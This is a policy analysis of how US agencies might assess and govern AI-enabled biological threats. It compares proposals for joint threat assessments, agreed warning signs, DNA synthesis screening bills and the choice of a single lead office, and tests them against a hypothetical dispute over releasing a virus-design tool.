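Companies also make safety decisions that affect everyone. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biological safeguards on its most powerful model after researchers complained that they were too strict. The change may have been right, since strict filters can block useful medical research. But a private company was making the same trade-off between research and security that divides federal agencies.

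Commercial interests may lead a company to exaggerate a danger to make its model look powerful, or to play it down to avoid a delay. They may also affect what it says about its rivals. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its tests indicated leading Chinese models had weaker protections than American ones. The finding is plausible, since CSIS had reported much the same about an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. But officials shouldn't have to rely on one company's claims about a competitor, which is why CAISI's assessments of foreign models are valuable.

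The reply is that no agency could take over the companies' work now. CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent director, while the developers have the models, the computers, the records of use and most of the people who understand the systems. The Burns affair shows how hard it is to recruit those people. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but his connection to the company still counted against him. Even if Congress matched Britain's spending of about $80 million a year, building a staff would take time. In the meantime, officials who ignored company findings would know less than they do today.

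This is a strong reason to keep working with the companies, though not to let them choose the questions. CAISI could repeat a few of the most important company tests and add some that no company runs. TRAINS could choose the tests, with NIH suggesting questions about pathogens and the Pentagon about weapons. That would cost far less than replacing the companies' testing programmes, and it would make the departments agree on which biological dangers they most wanted to measure. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company that objected to the questions could decline to provide its model.

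## Proposals for a shared assessment of the threat

A test of an AI model can show what information about pathogens the model can provide, but not whether anyone wants to use it or how the danger compares with the next influenza season. Departments get answers to those two questions from different sources, if at all. Several groups have proposed combining the answers through a regular report or a permanent office, and a former White House official wants a list of agreed warning signs. Most of these proposals are based on the assumption that departments with the same facts would rank the threat similarly.

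### A yearly intelligence assessment

*Policy Options for AIxBio* (AI combined with biology), a January 2024 paper by staff of the congressional National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), suggested a yearly threat assessment. Intelligence agencies would write it with experts from universities and industry, covering possible future threats and countermeasures. They would publish the assessment, keeping any secret material in a classified annex. The Commission was considering the idea but had not yet officially recommended it.

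The existing Annual Threat Assessment discusses AI in one section and biological weapons in another. A dedicated report would make analysts connect the two. The staff also expected the agencies to need more people trained in both fields. Hiring them might matter more than the report, because they would be available all year.

Secrecy would probably separate the report's evidence on capabilities from its evidence on intent. Scientists publish most of what they learn about AI models and laboratory methods, so the public part could cover capabilities well, but evidence about who is trying to build a weapon would go into the classified annex. A health official without a clearance would read that the tools are improving and learn little about whether anyone intends to misuse them, while an intelligence analyst would read both parts. The two could end up disagreeing more than they did before the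 report.

The Commission's staff answered the worry that nobody would act on the report by saying that its findings would justify different kinds of oversight, but they did not specify which finding should lead to which kind. In *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024), writing for four organisations that work on biosecurity, told the Commission that the government should define in advance which risks call for extra oversight. They would start with AI that makes it easier to bring back pandemic viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and AI that helps create new or enhanced agents able to start a pandemic.

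Hopkins and colleagues also disagreed with the staff about how officials should use the additional analysis that both groups wanted. The staff had proposed a separate study comparing American biotechnology with that of rival countries, so that oversight would not cause the United States to lose its lead. Hopkins and colleagues accepted such comparisons as one input but thought that protecting the public from pandemics should come first.

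### A biological threat unit at ODNI

The office best suited to write a yearly assessment, the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lost its independence in 2025. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that Gabbard, then the director, would fold the centre into the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies. She also planned to abolish the Strategic Futures Group and cut ODNI's staff to about 1,300, from nearly 2,000 when she took over.

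ODNI describes the centre as "refocused" and claims a saving of about $29 million a year. Moving biosecurity analysts into the council could help them contribute to joint assessments, but a saving that large suggests that much of the centre's work ended.

*American Biodefense* (Friedrichs 2026), which CSIS published under the title *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, recommends restoring a dedicated biological office at ODNI. Friedrichs, who ran the White House pandemic office under Biden, wrote the report with colleagues from a CSIS working group. The office would watch for foreign biological weapons programmes, distribute intelligence on biological threats to the rest of the government and speed up annual assessments of the risks from biotechnology, AI and computing. Much of this work would have to be secret, so Congress and the public would depend on whatever summary ODNI chose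 to release.

Permanent staff would have an advantage over a commissioned study because departments could ask them questions during the year. The office would also be cheap. If it cost as much as ODNI says it saved, its cost would equal about 0.1 per cent of the $30.3 billion that Friedrichs counts in existing federal biodefence funding.

Its weakness is that, unless Congress writes it into law, a director can close it as easily as Gabbard dismantled the old one. Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, sees "little to no desire" in Congress to change anything in this field. Friedrichs partly supports this view, writing that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but Congress has never fully funded one and no administration has fully carried one out.

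ODNI may now have more use for such an office. Jay Clayton became ODNI's director in August 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, and he also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, whose reported charter includes biosecurity. He could recreate the unit without waiting for Congress, and the Force would be an obvious first user of its work.

### The assessment the law already requires

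A 2021 law, *Update of national biodefense implementation plan* (U.S. Code, 2024), already requires the secretaries of Health and Human Services, Defense, Agriculture and Homeland Security to jointly assess natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. They must send the findings to twelve congressional committees and then update the plan that sets out each department's role. The law calls for an unclassified assessment with a classified annex where appropriate.

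On April 21, 2026, Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced S. 4363 to add engineering biology to the next edition. Engineering biology means redesigning cells and organisms to do particular jobs. The *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the departments assess the threat, describe their research on defences and identify gaps, overlaps and ambiguities in their legal powers. The bill does not mention AI, but its definition of risk includes the misuse of "methods, tools, or information" related to engineering biology. That wording clearly covers a biological design tool and probably a chatbot too.

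This proposal has the strongest safeguard against producing another report that nobody acts on. The departments would have to attach detailed draft legislation and an estimate of the money needed, so a committee that agreed with them could start work immediately. While preparing their recommendations, they would also have to consult life-science researchers who had received no federal grant or contract for five years. Those researchers work in the privately funded sector, which the government's screening and research rules largely don't cover.

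But the departments could lawfully avoid the new duty. It would apply to the first updated assessment they sent Congress after the bill passed, and existing law requires updates every two years only "as appropriate." If they never found an update appropriate, they would never have to write about engineering biology. The duty would also apply only once, although new AI models come out every few months.

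Joint authorship creates a different problem: four secretaries have to accept the text, and the quickest way to finish is to choose wording that none of them objects to. The Defense Department might want to call engineered pathogens a leading threat, while HHS might want to put natural outbreaks first. Both could accept a sentence warning that "a range of biological threats is growing," but it would not help anyone. Congress could make this less likely by requiring each department to state where it disagrees, which S. 4363 does not do.

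The bill would also restore annual briefings to Congress on the National Biodefense Strategy. The requirement for these briefings expired on March 1, 2025, shortly before key biosecurity offices were reorganised or disappeared. *Kaine & Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security*, from Senator Tim Kaine's office, cites those reorganisations and the age of the 2022 strategy as reasons for the bill. At the briefings, legislators could ask what each department had done about the last assessment.

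Legislators could check the answers against the budget. A separate provision of the U.S. Code, *Biodefense analysis and budget submission*, requires the White House budget office to show Congress each year how much every agency is requesting for biodefence, divided by purpose. One year's figures reveal little about priorities, but a change after a new assessment would reveal more. If all four secretaries signed a report calling engineered pathogens an urgent threat and none shifted any funding, legislators would have good reason to ask why.

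On November 16, 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed S. 4363 as an option for Congress. If the bill has not passed, alone or as part of another law, when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its text refers to the defence authorisation act for the 2027 fiscal year, which suggests the sponsors were considering attaching it to that act.

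### A single centre for AI risk information

A report that comes out every year or two will often describe models that companies have already replaced. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a continuous exchange instead. The White House would make ODNI the "federal fusion point" for information on AI risks. ODNI would contribute secret intelligence, and CAISI would contribute reports from companies and the results of outside tests. ODNI would then send warnings to agencies and companies in versions each could legally read.

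Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where officials and company employees with security clearances would work on the same material, beginning with biology. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center because that center brings together people from different intelligence agencies under rules that protect information about Americans. Few company employees could get clearances, so the new center would write less sensitive versions of its reports for everyone else. For example, it might tell a company which laboratory step to watch for without revealing which country was struggling with it or how analysts knew.

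The companies would report suspicious patterns of use and their test results, but would not hand over logs that identified users. The centre would stay separate from law enforcement. These limits would protect privacy and should make companies more willing to take part. They would also slow investigations, since the FBI would need the proper legal authority to get a user's identity from the company.

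The hardest of Hersman's conditions to meet is a firewall against using shared information to punish companies. Companies would probably insist on it after the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models. But if a company reported that its newest model could guide a beginner through making a virus, officials could hardly ignore the report. A workable rule might protect the company from penalties for what it reported while still letting the government require it to fix the model. Companies would have to trust officials to keep required fixes separate from penalties.

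Some proposals would not put an intelligence office at the centre. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and set up a national security working group under OSTP and the National Security Council. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, could be a point of contact for security agencies. It also mentions a group of senators' more ambitious idea for an information-sharing centre.

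The choice of host would affect what the government learned. ODNI would probably start with foreign adversaries and ask which of them AI could help, while CAISI would start with a model and ask what it could do. Neither is a health agency, so under either design someone would have to make sure that a virologist at NIH or CDC saw the technical claims before they were accepted as fact. ODNI is the more likely host for now, because the Super Intelligence Force that its director chairs is due to review how agencies learn of AI failures, according to Townhall.

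### Warning signs agreed in advance

Of the proposals, Raj Panjabi's needs the least agreement about how likely an attack is. Departments would only have to agree on how they would respond to particular events. Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds, including one for biological attack. Panjabi accepts that a line was crossed, but writes that "nothing followed" because nobody had decided beforehand what should. Anthropic's disclosure that month of five cases of biological misuse raised the same difficulty. One case involved a researcher studying how H5N1 influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but outsiders had no agreed way to tell whether the disclosure was a national warning or a company enforcing its terms of service.

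Rosen and Covino propose something similar for AI in general. ODNI would work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director on a set of indicators, and with the National Security Council to tie each indicator to a response, such as tighter export controls.

One of Panjabi's warning signs is an order for an AI-generated sequence of concern. The table shows one procedure the government could adopt for handling such orders. The division of work is hypothetical but relies largely on duties that agencies have or will acquire under the DNA screening policy.

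| Stage | What happens | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Software flags an order for DNA that appears to encode part of a toxin. The supplier holds the order and reports it. | The supplier and its screening service |
| Check on the buyer | Investigators find out whether the customer is genuine and has a good reason for the order. | FBI |
| Check on the sequence | Biologists judge whether the DNA could do what the software predicts. | CDC or a national laboratory, using NIST's standards |
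| Check on the AI | Testers look for a watermark and ask developers whether their tool produced the design. | CAISI |
| Confirmation | One official declares that the warning sign is real. | A person named in advance |
| Action | Other suppliers search for related orders, the FBI opens a full investigation and CAISI retests the AI tool. | The agencies named, on a fixed timetable |
| False alarm | The supplier ships the order. Everyone who received the alert learns why it was wrong. | The official who would have confirmed it |

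The check for AI involvement is the least reliable. A DNA sequence doesn't show whether a person or a model designed it, so Panjabi pairs this warning sign with watermarks and tracing tools for design software. An attacker who downloads an open tool might remove the watermark. The agencies should therefore stop a dangerous order whether or not AI was involved, and use the result of the AI check only to decide whether a model needs attention.

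False alarms would be common even with careful checks. Suppose suppliers flag 10,000 orders from legitimate scientists in a year and one from an attacker, and the later checks reach the right answer 99 per cent of the time. They would wrongly confirm about 100 of the legitimate orders, so an alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. The early steps therefore have to be minor and easy to reverse. Holding a vaccine researcher's package for two days does her little harm, but announcing her name or withdrawing an AI model from sale might do a great deal.

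Panjabi's team could check the 2023 H5N1 cases in Cambodia against data from earlier years. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-designed DNA orders, so officials might spend the first year mostly learning what is normal in a month. They could still follow Panjabi's example. After deciding that there was no emergency, he told the national security adviser that he would report back if the facts changed.

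Another of his warning signs is harder to turn into a procedure because it requires proof that AI has "substantially reduced" the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. After a result as uncertain as that of the 2025 trial with novices, a health official could say that the sign had not appeared, while a defence planner could say that nobody had ruled it out. The agencies would have to agree on a threshold beforehand, such as people with AI finishing the core tasks of a repeat trial at least twice as often as people without it. They might argue about the threshold for months, but they would do so before an emergency, when none of them yet knew which side the evidence would favour.

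### What happened with Covid-19

The intelligence agencies have already tried to reach a joint view on one biological question, the origins of Covid-19. ODNI released an updated assessment in August 2021. According to Koblentz's (2024) testimony to a Senate committee, the agencies all agreed that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon, and most judged that it was not genetically engineered. They split over whether it first reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident.

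The assessment was a partial success. It ruled out the most alarming explanation and made clear that the agencies disagreed about the rest, which a vaguer text might have hidden. But sharing an assessment did not make the agencies agree, even about a single past event, partly because evidence was missing. Koblentz thinks strongly held views will persist on both sides until there is an independent, international and transparent investigation.

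Scientists can repeat the trial of novices with newer models and more participants, whereas they cannot rerun the start of the pandemic. The results might help the departments agree on what AI can do. They would have a harder time agreeing on whether a hidden group intends to use it because, as in the search for the virus's origin, the people who know the answer may be determined to conceal it.

People who agree about what caused a pandemic may still disagree about which remedy works. *US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (2026), an opinion article in Infection Control Today, treats it as a contradiction that an administration that holds that the Covid-19 virus was engineered, and possibly a weapon, appears to be dismantling the country's biodefences. But someone who blames a laboratory for the pandemic may conclude that the government should restrict dangerous research, which is what President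 Trump ordered in May 2025. Someone else with the same belief might spend more on vaccines in case it happens again.

A shared assessment would therefore reduce disagreement among some departments but not others. It might lead officials who rank dangers by expected deaths to change their ranking, but it would not do so for planners who prepare for the worst case. A better estimate could still help those planners decide which defences to buy.

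It isn't clear that every department should have the same priorities. The Center for Global Security Research, summarising its 2026 workshop at Livermore, argues for several biosecurity strategies suited to different sectors, and for deterrence designed around particular attackers. A hospital system and a missile command can reasonably prepare for different things. Departments do need to agree on some facts, such as whether a particular DNA order is dangerous, and on what each will do about it. Of the proposals here, only the warning signs would commit departments to a response before they had agreed how worried to be.

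## Proposals for a single point of decision

Even if departments agree in advance on what a warning sign means, they can still dispute who may act on it. Several proposals would let one office make the final decision, or at least make it responsible for getting one. The main designs are a permanent biodefence office in the White House, a lead agency named by Congress, a regulator in the Commerce Department that relies on NIST for testing, and a coordination office for all of biotechnology with a committee of departments. They differ in how much power the office would have to control other departments' money, write binding rules and settle disputes.

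### A permanent White House office

In its 2015 *National Blueprint for Biodefense*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense proposed putting the vice president in charge of biodefence, with a White House council of departments and a unified budget.

A biodefence office could do little more than call meetings unless it had a formal role in reviewing departments' budgets, which matters more than its title. Each department sends its spending request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for review before the president submits a combined request to Congress. If the office took part in that review, it could send back a Pentagon or HHS request that ignored an agreed priority.

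The office could not write rules for private companies, because Congress has given that power to particular agencies. But it could tell those agencies what the president wanted and take a dispute to him within days.

The Defense Department and HHS would both give up some control over their spending. Which lost more would probably depend on where the office sat. If it were inside the National Security Council, security officials would attend most of the meetings, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would start with an advantage. A separate pandemic office would be better for HHS.

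This design is the least likely to survive a change of president. Congress created the existing pandemic office by law in 2022, so President Trump could not abolish it with an order, but the White House still emptied it in 2025. Congress can require an office to exist, but it has much less control over whether a president staffs it or listens to its advice.

### A lead agency chosen by Congress

An existing department has career staff, lawyers and laboratories, and would be harder for a new president to empty than a White House office. Congress could go further and set up a new agency, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) argue in the Federation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the United States "still lacks clear, accountable oversight for biological risks."

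One department would have trouble deciding for the others because cabinet secretaries are equals. Congress could authorise HHS to write biosecurity rules for universities and companies, but the committees that oversee the Pentagon are very unlikely to let HHS redirect Pentagon money. If the two departments seriously disagreed, the loser would appeal to the White House, and the president would need staff to handle the appeal.

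The department that Congress chose to lead would gain a great deal. If HHS led, defence officials would have to explain classified worries to civilians without clearances. If Defense led, scientists would worry about secrecy, and foreign governments might suspect that the work had an offensive purpose. The intelligence agencies don't regulate domestic research, so they are unlikely to be chosen and would instead supply evidence to the lead department.

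Members of Congress have already changed their minds about which department should lead on DNA screening. A House bill of July 2023 would have had HHS write the regulations, according to the summary on Congress Docket (2023). The leading Senate bill of 2026 would give that job to Commerce. Its sponsors may have chosen Commerce simply because the expertise was already moving to NIST, which is part of that department.

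### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. The bill would require DNA screening, provide a place to test new safeguards, and set up a review of who holds which biosecurity powers.

**Compulsory screening.** The Commerce Department would have a year to write screening regulations for any supplier, foreign or domestic, that sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The rules would apply regardless of who paid for the research, so they would cover sales to the private laboratories and individuals that the November 2026 policy leaves out.

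Suppliers would verify their customers and check orders against a list of dangerous sequences that Commerce maintained. They would also send privacy-protected information about suspicious orders to a shared system designed to detect attackers who split a sequence among several suppliers. Commerce could quickly add a sequence to the list provisionally, for example when an intelligence agency reported a new danger, so that suppliers would start checking orders for it.

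Auditors would test suppliers at random by posing as attackers. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The Attorney General could sue violators, and a court could order them to stop or fine individuals up to $500,000 and companies up to $750,000. A large supplier could afford the fine, but losing customers would hurt more, because nobody who receives federal funds for any purpose could buy from a supplier that did not comply.

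The sponsors tried to limit the burden. Suppliers could offer a faster review to universities with a good record, and would not have to check buyers of clearly harmless sequences. Commerce would have to review the regulations at least every two years, which partly addresses the worry about fixing a technical list in law. ARI had asked Congress to build in this kind of updating process.

S. 3741 would give NIST a year to set up a "governance sandbox", a controlled setting where officials and outside experts could try out new safeguards and forms of oversight. For example, they might compare ways of checking who may use a sensitive design tool. The bill does not suspend any rules for participants, unlike many sandboxes in finance, which let companies operate under relaxed rules.

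OSTP would have 90 days to list all federal biosecurity and biosafety powers, judge whether agencies use them effectively, and write a plan for consolidating them. It would have to tell Congress which powers, if any, belong in one body and whether that body would need to be created. The senators therefore postpone deciding whether biosecurity as a whole should have a single lead, and describe DNA screening as a "stopgap" until there is a broader strategy.

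The review has two weaknesses. Its 90-day deadline may be too short, since OSTP had the same time to replace the DNA screening framework in 2025 and took 18 months, and this task is larger. The deadlines for reporting to Congress and for starting to carry out the plan are also both 90 days after OSTP finishes, so the White House could begin reorganising before legislators had seen the plan, although only within existing law.

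HHS would lose the most under S. 3741. It wrote the 2010 and 2023 screening guidance, and the bill lets Commerce decide which departments to consult about the list. Defense and the intelligence agencies would give up little, since they don't regulate DNA sales now. Commerce would gain power over companies but not over other departments' budgets, and the bill would affect those departments mainly as buyers.

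It would be the most durable of the four designs because it would rest on a statute and formal regulations. But the review every two years would give each administration a lawful chance to revise the regulations, and Congress could still fail to fund audits.

Industry largely supports the bill. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's endorsers, along with NSCEB and the engineering biologists' group EBRC.

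The House bill, H.R. 10197, introduced on August 31, 2026, also has support from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives the bill's official purpose as improving the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce." That wording suggests that its rules would not depend on federal funding and might also cover exports.

NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge the bills. In NTI's version, Commerce would write the rules within a year and NIST would test the screening software, including against sequences designed with AI. The rules would also cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, whereas S. 3741 covers only sales to people in the United States.

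A merged bill would also need to address the November 2026 policy, which came out nine months after S. 3741. S. 3741 replaces earlier federal guidelines only if they are voluntary. A grant condition is arguably not voluntary, so the November policy might continue alongside the new regulations. Commerce would then certify suppliers under one system while HHS listed them under another, even though the law was meant to create a single regulator.

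### A coordination office for biotechnology

Representatives Stephanie Bice, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 2756, the *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*, in April 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The bill would create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. Its director would be the president's main adviser on biotechnology and would work with a committee of assistant secretaries or their equivalents.

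The bill names 13 participating agencies, including Defense, HHS and ODNI. Each would have one seat, giving the Pentagon the same formal weight as NASA. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, is not on the list, although the director could add it. The director would chair the committee jointly with two members elected by their colleagues for staggered terms. No department could hold an elected chair twice in a row, which would make it difficult for health or defence officials to dominate for long.

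The office would have little authority over money. Its director could "advise" OMB on tracking and adjusting departments' biotechnology spending, but OMB could ignore the advice. The director would also coordinate regulation but would not issue regulations.

The bill provides a way to resolve one kind of deadlock. If the office and the committee could not agree on how agencies should regulate a type of biotechnology product, OMB would negotiate an agreement between the agencies and oversee any changes to the rules. This procedure covers only product regulation, and the bill has no similar one for biosecurity, which is one of the office's many duties.

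No department would lose much. HHS, Defense and the intelligence agencies would keep their powers and gain an official place to hear one another's objections. The agencies that promote research and industry would gain the most, since economic productivity and competitiveness are central to the office's purpose.

The office would be more likely than the old pandemic office to survive a change of president. The bill authorises $132 million over five years through the National Science Foundation, which would also hire and pay the staff, so the money would not depend on the White House's own budget. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills, and a president could appoint a weak director or ignore a good one. After 20 years the office would hand most of its work to the committee.

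| Design | Budgets | Rules | Disputes | After a change of president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House office | Strong if it has a formal role in OMB's review | None of its own; directs agencies within existing law | Takes them to the president quickly | Easy to empty, even if Congress created it |
| Lead agency | Controls only its own money | Binding, if Congress grants the power | Other departments can appeal to the White House | Durable, though a new secretary may change its priorities |
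| Commerce regulator | Controls only its own money | Binding on everyone who sells DNA in the country | Decides on DNA orders after consulting others | Most durable, if Congress funds it |
| Biotechnology coordination office | Advises OMB | Coordinates other agencies' rules | OMB steps in on product regulation only | Exists in law for 20 years, but depends on the president's interest |

### Harvard, RAND and the Bipartisan Commission

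Many experts who want a stronger federal effort would divide it among several bodies. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends binding rules for advanced AI models, with a body such as CAISI setting the standards for biological tests. A new federal office would be responsible for biological data, and a team in HHS would coordinate outbreak detection across the government. The National Security Council would oversee the response to an incident of unknown origin. Homeland Security, Defense and HHS would jointly protect the biotechnology industry as critical infrastructure.

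Each assignment makes sense on its own, since HHS has expertise in disease surveillance and the National Security Council can convene every department in an emergency. But the boundaries between their roles are less clear, and both the HHS team and the National Security Council would have reason to take charge in the first days of an unusual outbreak. The report also criticises existing programmes for lacking a unifying structure. It proposes a National Institute for Bioresilience to combine AI, biological data and research on defences. The institute would involve at least five departments and agencies, and the report leaves Congress to decide which of them should lead.

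This conflicts directly with the Bipartisan Commission's 2015 plan. The Commission saw divided leadership as the main problem and wanted one very senior person to answer for the results. Sherwood-Randall, President Biden's former homeland security adviser, and her colleagues favored giving each task to the body that knows it best. Her White House experience may explain why the plan relies on the National Security Council in a crisis. That is also the part of the plan most weakened when a president cuts the council's staff.

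RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* on August 18, 2026. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, is a biologist who worked at OSTP and then built up NIST's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. The strategy has nine measures because an attacker might get around any one of them, but several together would make an attack slower and easier to detect.

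A single official could in principle run all nine of the safeguards in Guerra's argument, but the argument makes a lead agency with a narrow field less appealing. If Commerce ran biosecurity, it would probably handle DNA screening well and pay less attention to hospitals or foreign weapons programmes.

RAND also has a narrower focus than Harvard, concentrating on disasters at least ten times the scale of Covid-19. Guerra points out that natural diseases, including the influenza of 1918, have killed on that scale. The Harvard plan covers every kind of outbreak and extends to clinical trials, drug manufacturing and dependence on Chinese suppliers. An official with RAND's priorities would first fund whatever might stop an engineered pandemic, while one following the Harvard plan would spread the money across an entire industry. The case for a coordinator with budget authority is stronger under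 the Harvard plan, because far more programmes would compete for the money.

### The bills in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of the four designs. The Senate referred S. 3741 to its Commerce Committee in January, and PolicySoup lists H.R. 10197 as still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House referred H.R. 2756, which is meant to reduce fragmentation, to five committees. All three bills will lapse if they are not law by the time the new Congress begins in January 2027. NTI is aiming for a merged screening law early in that Congress, so it appears to have given up on getting one from the current Congress.

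A milder bill, H.R. 3029, has gone further. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee announced that the House passed it in July 2026. The bill would have NIST research DNA screening and bring together companies and public bodies to help develop standards, according to the committee's summary, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Suppliers would not have to follow the standards. Legislators found it easier to give NIST more research than to give Commerce power over an industry, and Hopkins names congressional gridlock among the main obstacles to a screening law.

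Members of Congress usually get around that gridlock by attaching unrelated measures to the defence authorisation act, which passes every year. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that the act already restricts federal purchases from named Chinese biotechnology companies. The rule on where intelligence agencies buy synthetic DNA probably came from the 2026 act, since the rule's deadline runs from December 18, 2025, the day that act became law.

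The public record on the 2027 act is clearer about proposals than results. NSCEB lists numbered House amendments based on its recommendations, most likely to the defence bill, though the list does not name it. One would have the State Department do more diplomacy on biosecurity, and others would have Energy and Commerce build facilities for biotechnology companies. Attaching S. 3741 to the defence act would do more to settle who decides than giving these departments separate tasks, but the listed amendments don't do that.

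Other bills would divide authority further. Representative Sheri Biggs introduced one in October that would have the Pentagon write its own strategy on foreign adversaries' biotechnology, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (2026). The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported that two others, from September, would give Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency new duties to protect biotechnology and genetic data. Their House sponsors include Bice and Khanna, who also proposed the coordination office. The proposals are consistent, because a coordination office presupposes that many agencies will keep their own responsibilities. But each new duty makes a single lead harder to create later,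 because another department and another committee would stand to lose authority.

NSCEB (2026) counted 32 standalone bipartisan bills containing its recommendations as of August 1. The bills show wide interest in biotechnology, but it is much easier to agree that the government should act than to agree on who should be in charge.

### A dispute over releasing a design tool

A hypothetical case shows how the four designs would work. A university team with NIH money has trained a tool that redesigns the outer shells of viruses. Doctors working on gene therapy want it because a modified shell can carry a treatment past a patient's immune system. Defence officials object that the same method might help a dangerous virus evade immunity. The team plans to post the tool online for anyone to download.

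Nobody in the government currently has to make this decision. The July 2026 research policy leaves it to the university, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has passed no law creating broad regulatory authority over AI.

**The director of a White House office** would bring together NIH, the Pentagon and CAISI and first establish the facts, such as how much better the tool is than those already online. The group might find a compromise, such as having the university let verified researchers use the tool on its own servers without publishing the model. If NIH and the Pentagon still disagreed, the president or a senior adviser could decide, and NIH could write the decision into its grant terms.

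That would not work for a private developer with no grant. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make leading AI developers adopt feasible safeguards. Using it to stop a small laboratory from giving away software would stretch the law and would probably bring a free-speech challenge in court.

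If one agency took the lead, the choice of agency would largely decide the case in advance. HHS would probably allow the release, perhaps with conditions, because it would focus on patients who need gene therapy. Defense would probably refuse because an enemy could download the capability. The losing department would appeal to the White House, so the lead agency would settle only the disputes that other departments did not care enough to appeal.

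**Under the Commerce regulator in S. 3741**, the team could publish, because the bill gives Commerce power over DNA orders but not over design software. Commerce could still reduce the danger by having NIST use the tool to generate test sequences, see which screening systems miss them, and get suppliers to fix the gaps. This would help against an attacker who has to buy DNA, but not against a hostile state that makes its own, which is the threat the Pentagon worries about most.

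Congress could close this gap by adding the Harvard plan's compulsory tests for AI systems above set levels of computing power and biological capability. But if the tests applied only to systems that exceeded both levels, they might not cover a dangerous biological design tool, because such tools are much smaller than the leading chatbots.

Under H.R. 2756, which would create a coordination office, the committee would discuss the tool for designing viral shells, and HHS and Defense would each have one seat. The bill has voting rules for choosing the elected chairs but none for settling a security dispute. OMB could step in only if the tool counted as a type of biotechnology product, and it isn't obvious that software would. The office's director could ask the president to decide, but the Secretary of Defense could do that even without the office.

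In all four cases, the outcome depends heavily on whether the team may publish while officials are still arguing. Delay favours the researchers if they may, but if they must wait for approval, the Pentagon could block publication by never replying. Congress could set a fixed period, such as 60 days, after which the team could publish unless a named official had objected in writing with reasons. Neither side could then gain much by stalling. S. 3741 and H.R. 2756 do not include such a deadline for AI tools, and adding one might do more good than creating a new office.

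### The case against a single lead

Several agencies looking at the same question can catch one another's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, three agencies review design tools, each misses 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, and any of them can block a release. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a dangerous tool only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single reviewer.

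This protection would also deprive medical researchers of some tools that they could have used safely. If each agency also wrongly objects to 10 per cent of harmless tools, at least one agency will object to 27 per cent of them. The agencies' mistakes may not be independent, however. If all three relied on the same CAISI test and the test was wrong, the second and third reviews would add very little.

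This is a good argument for separate reviews, but one official could still make the final decision after receiving three independent opinions. She would sometimes overrule the agency that was right, so some of the protection would be lost, but she could also dismiss a weak objection that would otherwise have blocked a useful tool. The main safeguard would be to let each agency run its own tests of the tool and to put every disagreement in writing, so that Congress and later officials could see who had been right.

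The other common objection is that a single lead would impose its own bias on everyone else. The bills support this objection. S. 3741 would require Commerce to avoid unnecessary burdens on industry, and H.R. 2756 would make competitiveness part of the coordination office's purpose. Regulatory capture is a particular danger for a department that also promotes American business. Having NIST do the testing would help less than it seems, because NIST is part of Commerce and its head reports to the Commerce secretary.

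Spreading authority across departments still leaves the decision subject to the bias of whichever one happens to control the next step. Under the present arrangement, the design tool would go online because the funding agency's rules exempt computer work and the Pentagon has no formal way to object. Rotating the chairs, as H.R. 2756 would, is a reasonable remedy for a committee that only coordinates. A body with real power would need stronger checks, such as a right for other departments to appeal to the president by a fixed date.

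The hardest objection to answer is that a president could neglect a single lead. When the White House lost its biosecurity staff in 2025, the FBI could still investigate suspicious DNA orders and CDC could still watch for outbreaks, because they had their own powers and people. If one White House office had held all of that authority, much more of the work could have stopped.

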